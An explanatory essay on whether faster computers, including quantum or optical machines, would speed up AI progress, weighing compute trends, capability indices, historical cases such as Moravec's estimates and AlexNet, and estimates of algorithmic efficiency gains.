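# Would faster hardware accelerate AI progress?

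## What faster hardware and faster AI progress mean

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) requires enormous amounts of calculation, and for most of the past decade its advances came largely from using more. Many people conclude that faster computers would make AI improve faster. In the popular version of this claim, AI will advance rapidly once quantum or optical computers leave the laboratory. Quantum computers calculate with the states of very small physical systems, such as single atoms, and optical computers calculate with light instead of electric current. Koetsier (2026), in *Quantum computing + AI + agents = AGI?*, asked whether quantum computing and today's best AI might together produce some form of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In the trade press, EE World's *Quantum computing and AI will be a case of 1 + 1 = 3*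 lists faster training of AI models as a key benefit of quantum machines.

In 2013 Google and NASA opened a laboratory around a quantum machine from the Canadian firm D-Wave, hoping to improve the training of machine-learning algorithms. A year later a paper in *Nature Physics* showed that the machine did AI work no better than an ordinary graphics chip, according to Hindustan Times' *AI and quantum computers will be frenemies*.

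A computer can be faster in several senses, and a gain in one may not improve the others. "Accelerate" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that AI moves ahead once by a fixed amount or that it improves more quickly every year from then on.

### How developers train and run a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and a large model has many billions of weights. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, the model works through examples during training, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Developers begin with pre-training on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training,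 they refine the model on narrower material and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference.

The work that hardware does for AI is nearly all arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. "Compute" is the amount of calculation done or available. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

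AI developers use compute for training, experiments and inference (running trained models). Training compute produces the finished model. Experimental compute goes into research runs that test whether a new method works and never become a released model. Inference has mattered more since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, because they write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more calculation per question. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies spend most of their compute budget on research and development. A machine that only made it cheaper to answer users' questions would therefore not lower most of that spending, though it might still earn its owner money to spend on research.

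### What "faster" can mean for a computer

Suppose a new chip does twice as many operations per second as the old one but costs three times as much. Speed per chip has doubled, but price-performance, the calculation per second that one dollar of hardware buys, has fallen. A developer with a fixed budget can buy a third as many chips and gets two thirds of the calculation per second. If the new chip also draws twice the power, performance per watt is unchanged, so a data centre that already uses all the power it can get can run only half as many chips, and its total output stays the same.

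Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory per second. If a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes and the chip reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, reading all the weights takes a fortieth of a second. A model that needs all its weights for every word can therefore produce at most 40 words per second for a single user, however quickly the chip multiplies.

Serial speed is how fast one chain of dependent steps finishes, while throughput is the total work finished per second across all tasks. A chain of 1,000 steps that take a millisecond each needs one second. Adding another chip doesn't shorten that time, because each step needs the result of the one before. But a million chips could run a million such chains in the same second. More money therefore buys more throughput, but it buys more serial speed only if someone has built a faster chip.

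For a training run, several of these quantities meet in an identity, which holds by definition:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed used × time

The third factor, utilization, is included because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For example, 100,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 1% rise in any one factor raises the total by 1%. Economists call the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% an elasticity, so the elasticity here is one.

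A chip that is twice as fast doubles training compute only if the developer buys the same number of chips, keeps them equally busy and runs them for as long. The developer may well choose instead to finish the same run in half the time or with half the chips. Neither choice makes that model more capable, although both free up time or money for the next one.

### Better methods and effective compute

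As hardware improves, researchers also find methods and data that get more out of the same amount of computation. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches that level with a quarter of the compute, efficiency has risen fourfold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, describes these gains as enlarging the compute budget. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer with twice the training compute and methods four times as efficient has eight times the effective compute. GPT-5 is probably an example of higher algorithmic efficiency, since it does better than its predecessor GPT-4.5 on a range of tests and OpenAI likely trained it with less compute.

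How fast efficiency rises is very uncertain. The estimates Epoch AI collected have error bars running from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The institute's newsletter gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and attributes much of the increase to better training data rather than to algorithms in the strict sense.

The simple product is also flawed because it assumes that a better method saves the same factor of compute at every size of training run, while some methods save more in larger runs. Epoch AI cites a comparison between the LSTM, an older type of neural network, and the transformer, the type behind nearly all current language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale. This is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its advantage grows with the compute used. Where such improvements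 are common, the contributions of hardware and ideas are hard to separate, because part of an idea's value appears only when there is enough hardware to use it at scale.

### A single jump and a steeper line

The two meanings of "accelerate" are easy to see on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by ten. Anything that grows by the same factor every year appears as a straight line, whose slope shows the growth rate. Training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so its line rises about 0.7 of a step each year.

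Suppose that chips become ten times faster overnight, at the same price and power draw, and that nothing else changes. Training compute jumps tenfold, which puts developers about 17 months ahead of where they would otherwise have been, and they stay that far ahead. This gain may be large and valuable, but it happens only once, and training compute then grows at the same rate as before.

A lasting increase in the rate of hardware improvement would have a much smaller effect at first than the tenfold jump. AI chips' performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023. If that rate rose to 100%, spending stayed on its old path, and the whole improvement went into training, training compute would grow 6.7-fold a year instead of fivefold. After one year, developers would have only a third more training compute than they would have had otherwise. The faster growth would take nearly eight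 years to overtake the tenfold jump, and its lead would keep widening after that.

The 49% also matters because it is already part of present AI progress. Epoch AI names better chips as one of three sources of the fivefold growth, along with larger numbers of chips and longer training runs. If chips keep improving at their usual pace, AI progress will continue at its present rate, and only faster improvement would accelerate it. The usual pace comes in jumps, so a new product that doubles performance per dollar is normal. Price-performance was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, for example, and then roughly doubled as Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips, came to take most new spending.

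The steady improvement of ordinary chips is a serious obstacle for any new kind of machine. At 49% a year, price-performance rises about 54-fold in ten years. If that trend held, a quantum or optical computer that reached the market in ten years with ten times the price-performance of today's chips would have less than a fifth of the price-performance of the ordinary chips then on sale. The trend may not hold. But a new machine that only took over when ordinary chips stopped improving would maintain the current pace of AI progress rather than accelerate it, though that would still be very valuable.

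### Measuring the pace of AI progress

Compute is an input. To tell whether AI itself has sped up, researchers need a measure of what models can do, and single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) serve badly, since models often go from failing one to nearly perfect scores within a few years or even months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that

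score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1 and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they looked for the values of C, D and α that fit best. Because benchmarks of different difficulty overlap in the models that have taken them, an old model and a new one can stand on the same scale without sharing a single test.

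The units are arbitrary: Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Ten points should represent the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale, so a change in the yearly gain indicates faster or slower progress. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon. That horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

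The best score has lately risen by 14 to 15 points a year. Epoch AI, with data accessed on 1 September 2026, finds a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The record rose from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In an earlier Epoch AI analysis that went back to December 2021, the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after. The oldest scores in that analysis are very uncertain, so the recent rate is more certain than the size of the speed-up.

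The index is a single number, so it cannot show that a model is good at some things and poor at others. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark, and worse on one involving images, than their overall score predicted. A specialised model can score low even if it excels in its own field. Developers can also inflate a model's score by tuning it to well-known benchmarks. Finally, every new batch of data shifts older values slightly.

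Even so, the ECI shows both kinds of gain at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicted later models. On three of the measures, including the ECI, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. In Epoch's September data, the gap between the two lines grew from 4.7 points in mid-September 2024 to 8.3 by the end of February 2025, whereas a one-time gain alone would have left it at 4.7.

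Developers had begun to use more reinforcement learning in training and to let models use more compute at inference. These changes came within the same few months, so it is hard to credit the speed-up to any one of them. It did not come from a new kind of computer. The speed-up may also be narrower than it looks. The three measures that showed it lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. The fourth, based on programming tasks with few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

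Any gain from faster hardware would have to be distinguished from the same scatter. Epoch AI's fitted line reaches 170 points on 1 January 2027, and the 90% range for the next record-setting model is 166 to 176, a spread that equals almost nine months of progress. A one-time gain of two or three points from a new machine would probably be undetectable. A steeper slope would eventually show, but only after enough new models had come out to distinguish it from a lucky run of releases.

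## The view that computing power sets the pace

In the early 1970s, the orthodox view in AI was that computers were already powerful enough. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, wrote that existing machines were sufficient for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. His student Hans Moravec was then trying to get a computer to judge distances from pairs of camera images. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his mainframe was far too slow to do even that one task in real time, so the work of a whole nervous system had to be even further out of reach.

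### Moravec's thirty-year freeze

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI machines tend to improve "at the same pace that AI researchers get access to faster hardware". He first estimated how much hardware a human-like machine needs. The retina checks about a million points for edges and movement ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions per check, so a computer would need to run 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

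Moravec then looked at how much computing power AI researchers had. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding had shrunk, and more and more research groups bought cheaper machines instead of more powerful ones. On Moravec's scale even a 100-MIPS robot only matches a housefly, so he would have expected thirty years of disappointing results. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

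Moravec compares the rest of AI with computer chess. Chess brought publicity, so computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the freeze, and the programs improved steadily until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. This is the best evidence in the article, because chess and the rest of AI went through the same decades with very different hardware. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because those fields looked limited by computing. These researchers chose problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster machines might not have helped there.

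Hanson also asked whether funders should then dismiss most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a small model in which human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a researcher's computer has 100 MIPS in year 1, and the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary computers succeed in year 20. Ten researchers with computers a hundred times as powerful could succeed in year 14, but only if they made all the necessary discoveries themselves. Moravec did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error.

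In this model, a single hundredfold improvement in hardware brings the result six or seven years sooner. If the cost of computing halved every six months instead, the wait would fall from twenty years to about ten. Both figures hold only while hardware is the scarcest input. Moravec accepted that if a few researchers received enormous computing power overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore".

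His forecasts are a weaker part of the case. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay from the late 1970s, he put the gap between computers and nervous systems at a factor of a million and thought machines might equal humans within about a decade. By 1998 he expected cheap computers with enough power in the 2020s. AI became much more capable around then, but developers train it in data centres with many thousands of chips, not on the $1,000 machines he had in mind. The match in dates is therefore poor evidence for his estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain.

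### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) drew a related conclusion from seventy years of AI research: "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He meant search, in which a program tries many possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves, and learning, in which it adjusts itself to data or to the results of games against itself.

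His argument starts from the falling price of computing. The price changes little during a typical research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This works at first, but the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge makes the program more complicated and less able to use extra computing. Meanwhile, computing keeps getting cheaper, until a simpler program that relies on search or learning overtakes the hand-built one.

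Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, but Deep Blue won by massive search. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with self-play succeeded at Go. In a speech-recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical methods that used much more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learn from examples displaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes.

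Sutton's claim is about which methods win, and only its last step bears on the pace of progress. If search and learning methods can't succeed until computing is cheap, faster hardware should bring their successes sooner. But somebody also has to invent the methods. Go programs improved significantly in 2006 because of a new search method, as Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) note in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. Sutton also chose his cases in hindsight, from fields where heavy computation had already won. A fair test would include search and learning methods that had plenty of computing power and still failed.

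### Graphics processors and AlexNet

AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts photographs into categories, is probably the best-known case of an idea that became practical only when hardware improved. Most of the ideas behind it were old. Backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, dates from 1963 according to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), and other researchers reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, appeared in 1982, and researchers were training them with backpropagation by 1989. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories then built LeNet, a small convolutional network that could read handwritten digits, and cash machines used it to read cheques.

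Ordinary processors (CPUs) were too slow for much larger networks. A CPU can carry out almost any set of instructions, but it works through them one at a time and exchanges data with memory over a single channel. Neural networks need huge numbers of matrix multiplications, which consist of simple multiplications and additions, most of which can run at the same time. Graphics processors (GPUs), originally designed for video games and film animation, are good at running such calculations in parallel. Researchers began to train neural networks on them in the 2000s.

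*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million adjustable parameters, trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. According to the abstract, the right category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 18.9% of the test photographs, considerably better than earlier results. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Removing any of the convolutional layers made the results worse, and the network's size was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long the researchers were willing to wait for training. They expected to do better "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

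Hooker shows how much the chips mattered by comparing two projects. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores, the separate processing units inside CPUs, for a network that recognised cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

The change of chip, together with more data, therefore made an old idea practical within a few years. Work on ImageNet, the source of AlexNet's photographs, had begun only in 2006, so a network of this size would have had far less to learn from in the 1990s, even on a modern GPU. The games industry had already created a market for GPUs, so AI researchers could buy one instead of waiting for someone to invent a chip for AI.

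### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Moravec attributed AI's slow decades to programs having too little computing power, while Hooker thinks that neural networks had the wrong kind. Engineers built special AI computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but designed most of them for programs that reason with logical rules, the leading approach at the time.

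In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec described trying to run a robot-mapping program in 1992 on a CM-2 Connection Machine with 4,096 tiny processors linked in a grid. He tried half a dozen approaches, but communication delays between the processors kept him from getting more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop computer. In his experience, it took about five years to get special-purpose vision hardware and its software working properly, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less money.

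Current AI chips are also specialised, but for matrix multiplication. That makes neural networks cheaper to train and unusual ideas relatively more expensive to try. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that should handle rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and similar chips, so experiments with it are slow. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, a rival to the transformer that might be better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware.

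A quantum or optical computer might suit some neglected idea as well as GPUs suited neural networks, and the gain could then be much larger than its speed on today's models would suggest. But it would enter a field whose models and software were designed around GPUs, and it would need patient investors. Hooker puts the cost of developing a next-generation chip at $30 million to $80 million over two to three years, and the lead time for hardware made from new materials at 10 to 20 years. She lists quantum and optical computing among the riskier directions, for which funding is the bottleneck because they have no immediate commercial use. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) proposes, as a partial remedy, that researchers write algorithms for a future machine before it is widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it.

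Hooker admits that the evidence for hardware lotteries is limited, because nobody can rerun history to see whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Neural networks count as an example only because they eventually succeeded. There may or may not be other ideas that would do as well on new hardware.

### Computing power's share in five fields

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure the effect of computing power directly. They collected decades of records on five fields and, for each, fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of the computing power used. On such a line, every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount to performance. They then calculated how much of the variation in performance each line accounts for.

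| Field | Data | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 observations since 1957 | 242 Elo points (a rating of playing strength) | 88% |
| Go | 104 observations since 1990 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather | 18 to 22 observations for each forecast length, from 3 to 7 days | Temperature error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% |
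| Protein folding | 5 models | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration | 33 observations, all from BP | Drilling success higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

The last two rows are based on little data. Of about 200 publications on protein folding, only five included enough information to calculate the computing power used. For oil, Thompson and colleagues had meant to study four companies but dropped three because the records were too sparse or unreliable. The 85% figure also applies only after they removed a long-term trend, because drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites.

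Taken at face value, the chess figures imply that faster hardware could speed up progress. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year while their computing power grew by 38% a year, and on the fitted line that growth accounts for about 34 of those points. A single tenfold jump in computing power would have matched more than six years of normal progress. If computing power had grown by 90% a year, the yearly gain from hardware would have doubled to about 68 points. On the same line, steady gains in playing strength require computing power that keeps multiplying.

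But chess programmers were improving their algorithms over the same decades, so a regression on computing power alone attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to computing power. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the share of computing power as implicitly including the algorithm changes needed to harness it. They defend a causal reading with evidence from outside the regression. The US weather agency, for instance, can test whether a forecast that has to finish in one hour gets better when it runs for two, before the agency buys a faster computer. Owners of such systems have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on more computing power, which would make little sense if it did not help. A further check for chess is that Deep Blue's engineers expected about 200 points from every tenfold increase in speed, not far below the 242 in the regression.

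These arguments make it very likely that more computing power improved performance in all five fields, but they don't confirm the percentages. Thompson and colleagues cite a test indicating that a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more hardware. Old programs also play much better on new machines. Better algorithms and better hardware each contributed a great deal, which is easy to miss when one of them is given a figure of 88%.

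### Hardware as a cause of better algorithms

Programmers did not write a chess program that could have beaten Kasparov on a 1994 computer until years later, when they had much faster machines to test it on. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, used this example to make a general argument about AI. In comparisons of algorithmic efficiency, the computing that a new algorithm saves counts as progress from ideas. The commenter objects that these comparisons count faster hardware only as a way to run the finished algorithm faster, and leave out the computing that researchers used to find it.

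According to the commenter, expensive computing would have held back ideas in several ways. Researchers would have spent their time on small adjustments with no lasting value and skipped much of the trial and error that published papers leave out. They could have tested good ideas only at a small scale, where the results would have convinced nobody. Another participant said that the team behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, tried something like 17 configurations before one worked, and might have given up earlier if each had cost twice as much. On this view, if a comparison attributes half of AI's progress to hardware, that half is only a loose lower bound on hardware's contribution.

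The commenter supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose computers had stopped improving in 2011, when a new Nvidia graphics card had 3 gigabytes of memory. If hardware accounted for only half of progress, AI would have continued to improve at half speed. By 2023 it would have reached its actual 2017 level, with a program that could beat every Go professional, and GPT-4 would have followed about a decade later, all on 2011 graphics cards. The commenter finds this absurd, and it is hard to believe.

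Other participants accepted that research needs computing but disagreed about what kind. One replied that better algorithms come from many fairly small runs, so limiting the largest training runs would not stop algorithms from improving. Another suggested that a capability needs a minimum amount of computing to work. Above that minimum, researchers can choose to work on larger runs or better methods, and how much progress comes from each depends partly on that choice. If so, hardware's importance changes over time and is greatest just before an idea becomes feasible, as it was for neural networks before GPUs.

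The claim of a lower bound also leaves out the effect of ideas on hardware. Better algorithms make AI more useful, which leads companies to spend more on computing, so some of the growth in hardware is due to ideas. And when progress needs both, removing either one could stop most of it. In that sense, hardware and ideas could each be responsible for more than half of progress, so their shares need not add up to 100%.

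Even if the thought experiment is right, it describes a world with much less computing than researchers had, whereas faster chips would give them more. A shortage of computing can slow research badly even if a surplus would not speed it up as much. If a researcher has ten promising experiments and enough computing for one, ten times the computing lets them run all ten. If they already have enough for nine, the same increase lets them run only one more, and after that they need new ideas to test. Decades of history cannot show which situation is closer to the present one, because AI researchers were short of computing for most of that time. Finding out requires experiments that vary the amount of computing and measure the effect on the research.

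## The view that ideas, data and money set the pace

People who think that ideas limit AI progress sometimes imagine giving today's researchers a machine-learning textbook from the future. The researchers could probably build much better systems on the chips they already own, because they would know which methods work and could skip the failed attempts. If so, present chips can do far more than anyone gets out of them, and researchers lack the knowledge to use them fully.

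### Present methods on old amounts of compute

Researchers can try a small version of this thought experiment by running today's methods with the small amounts of compute used in the past. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes a test in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took a network that LeCun's group had built in 1989 and added training techniques invented since. With no extra compute or data, its error rate fell by more than half. But when Karpathy tried a miniature vision transformer, a much newer design, with the same amount of compute, it did badly, which suggests that some of the methods known in 2022 would have been no use on a computer from 1989.

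Language models allow similar comparisons. Epoch AI points to gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small 2025 model, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and Karpathy's nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, roughly 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, offers a guess at the causes: hardware six times cheaper, learning algorithms five times better, software that uses the chips 2.5 times more efficiently, and an eightfold gain from better training text. If that guess is right, the methods and data of 2026 would have cut GPT-2's cost to about $430 on 2019 hardware.

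Another argument for the ideas view is that researchers have often wasted compute, which they would be unlikely to do if it were their scarcest input. In 2017 a contest named DawnBench challenged teams to train an image classifier cheaply. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Newer chips, cheaper cloud services, better algorithms and fuller use of each chip all contributed. Still, large savings had been available and few people had looked for them. That may only mean that engineers' time was more expensive than extra compute. A company with 100,000 chips has much more reason to tune its software than a university group with eight.

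Whether the textbook argument counts against faster chips depends on how researchers find good ideas. Faster chips would save researchers little time if promising ideas are rare but usually work, because the researchers would mostly need to think. But if promising ideas are common and most of them fail, researchers have to test many of them, so the ideas in the textbook must have taken a lot of compute to discover.

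### When the hardware is ready before the program

In the strongest version of the ideas view, hardware is already sufficient for human-level AI, and more of it adds little until someone finds the right program. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined this possibility in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They were answering an argument, which they attribute to Moravec among others, that cheap computers would exceed the brain's processing power within several decades, the software would probably follow within another two decades, and human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060. Critics usually attack the second step, because people could have fast enough computers and still not know how to write the software.

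Sandberg summarised the case in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suggested that AI depends on rare insights that must come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year would probably not beat a thousand people working for ten, since researchers need the results of one experiment before they can plan the next.

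Hardware keeps improving while researchers search for the program, so by the time they find it, they have much more computing power than it needs. Shulman and Sandberg describe this surplus as a hardware overhang. It would allow the owners to run many copies of the new AI, or to run it very fast, and those copies could then work on improving AI. If the program arrives ten years after the hardware was good enough for it, and price-performance has grown by 49% a year, the money that would once have run a single copy now runs 54. If price-performance has doubled every year, it runs about 1,000. In this scenario, faster chips do not make the program arrive sooner, but they make the change far more abrupt. If hardware is the obstacle instead, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing its makers can afford, and progress after that will be more gradual.

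Sandberg's historical evidence was weaker than it looked. By Moravec's account, the typical AI program got almost none of the growth in computing power before 1990, so those years are weak evidence of what more hardware would have done. Two years after Sandberg's blog post, AlexNet succeeded with ideas that were decades old, so the ideas came before the hardware they needed. Developers have trained their best recent models with about as much compute as they could get. But present methods may stop improving before they reach human-level AI, and Sandberg's argument would then apply to whatever idea has to replace them.

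### Measuring how fast methods improve

A milder claim is that methods improve faster than chips. To test it, Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of well-known later networks to the accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet and counted the FLOP each needed. That copy's five best guesses included the right category for 79.1% of the test photographs. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs and half as much calculation per pass. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

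Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the doubling of components on a chip about every two years, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient. Multiplied together, the two gains would cut the cost of training a model to AlexNet's accuracy nearly 500-fold. But the figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30.

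The choice of target matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an easier or harder one can change the measured rate about tenfold. An old network can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. It may never reach a hard one with any realistic amount, and then algorithms get nearly all the credit. To avoid choosing a target, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation to data on more than a hundred image-recognition models:

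accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here σ is the S-shaped function that also appears in the ECI, C is effective compute and D is effective data, both on logarithmic scales. Each rises with the amount of compute or data used and with the year of publication, which stands for better methods. In the fit, a year of better methods helped as much as using about 2.5 times the compute. That is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

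The share of AI progress credited to algorithms depends on whether one imagines changing the algorithms or the compute first. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over every possible order, and Epoch AI summarises their result as roughly 45% for algorithms, 45% for compute and 10% for data. Older kinds of software allow a more direct test. In one example that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, researchers ran old and new programs for mathematical optimisation on old and new computers. The computers had become about 20 times faster, while the programs had improved ninefold on one class of problem and fiftyfold on another.

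For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They looked only at pre-training. Ho and colleagues later used their capability scores, which also reflect some of the gains from post-training, in this equation:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

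The constant k measures how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same, and b measures the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. On average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

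*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a still higher estimate. For each of several capability levels, it tracks the smallest amount of training compute that any model had used to reach that level. The median rate of decline is 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average is 60-fold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
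|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, from 2012 | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, with some post-training | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing language models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (forecast for the following year) |

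### Why the estimates differ

The rows of the table measure different things, so the range from 1.7-fold to 60-fold a year does not show that progress sped up. Pre-training figures leave out the gains from reasoning models, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly tenfold on some tests. MIRI's figure is for catching up, which is easier than reaching a new level for the first time. A company catching up can use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

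The estimates also depend on very few models. In Ho and colleagues' work, the LLaMA 2 family gives an efficiency gain of fourfold a year and the LLaMA 3.1 family gives twentyfold, mainly because capability rose less with compute in the LLaMA 3.1 family, so more of the overall progress is attributed to better methods. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved that much every month, it would rise 244-million-fold a year.

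*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. But this is the price of running models rather than training them, and part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the most sceptical reading. Its author, who admits to having no experience of training language models, thinks that apart from the transformer and the right settings for it, core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018. That is about 30% a year, slower than the recent improvement in chips. Much of the rest would be better data, or engineering that companies may count twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' speed, then buys more chips, and the extra communication between them cuts this to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to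 60%. Their work is valuable, but it only restores what the new chips should have delivered, so counting it as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain on top of the larger number of chips counts it twice. Improvements that depend on scale make the totals even harder to interpret. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found only about an eightfold total gain in very small training runs, compared with a published estimate of 22,000-fold over a decade.

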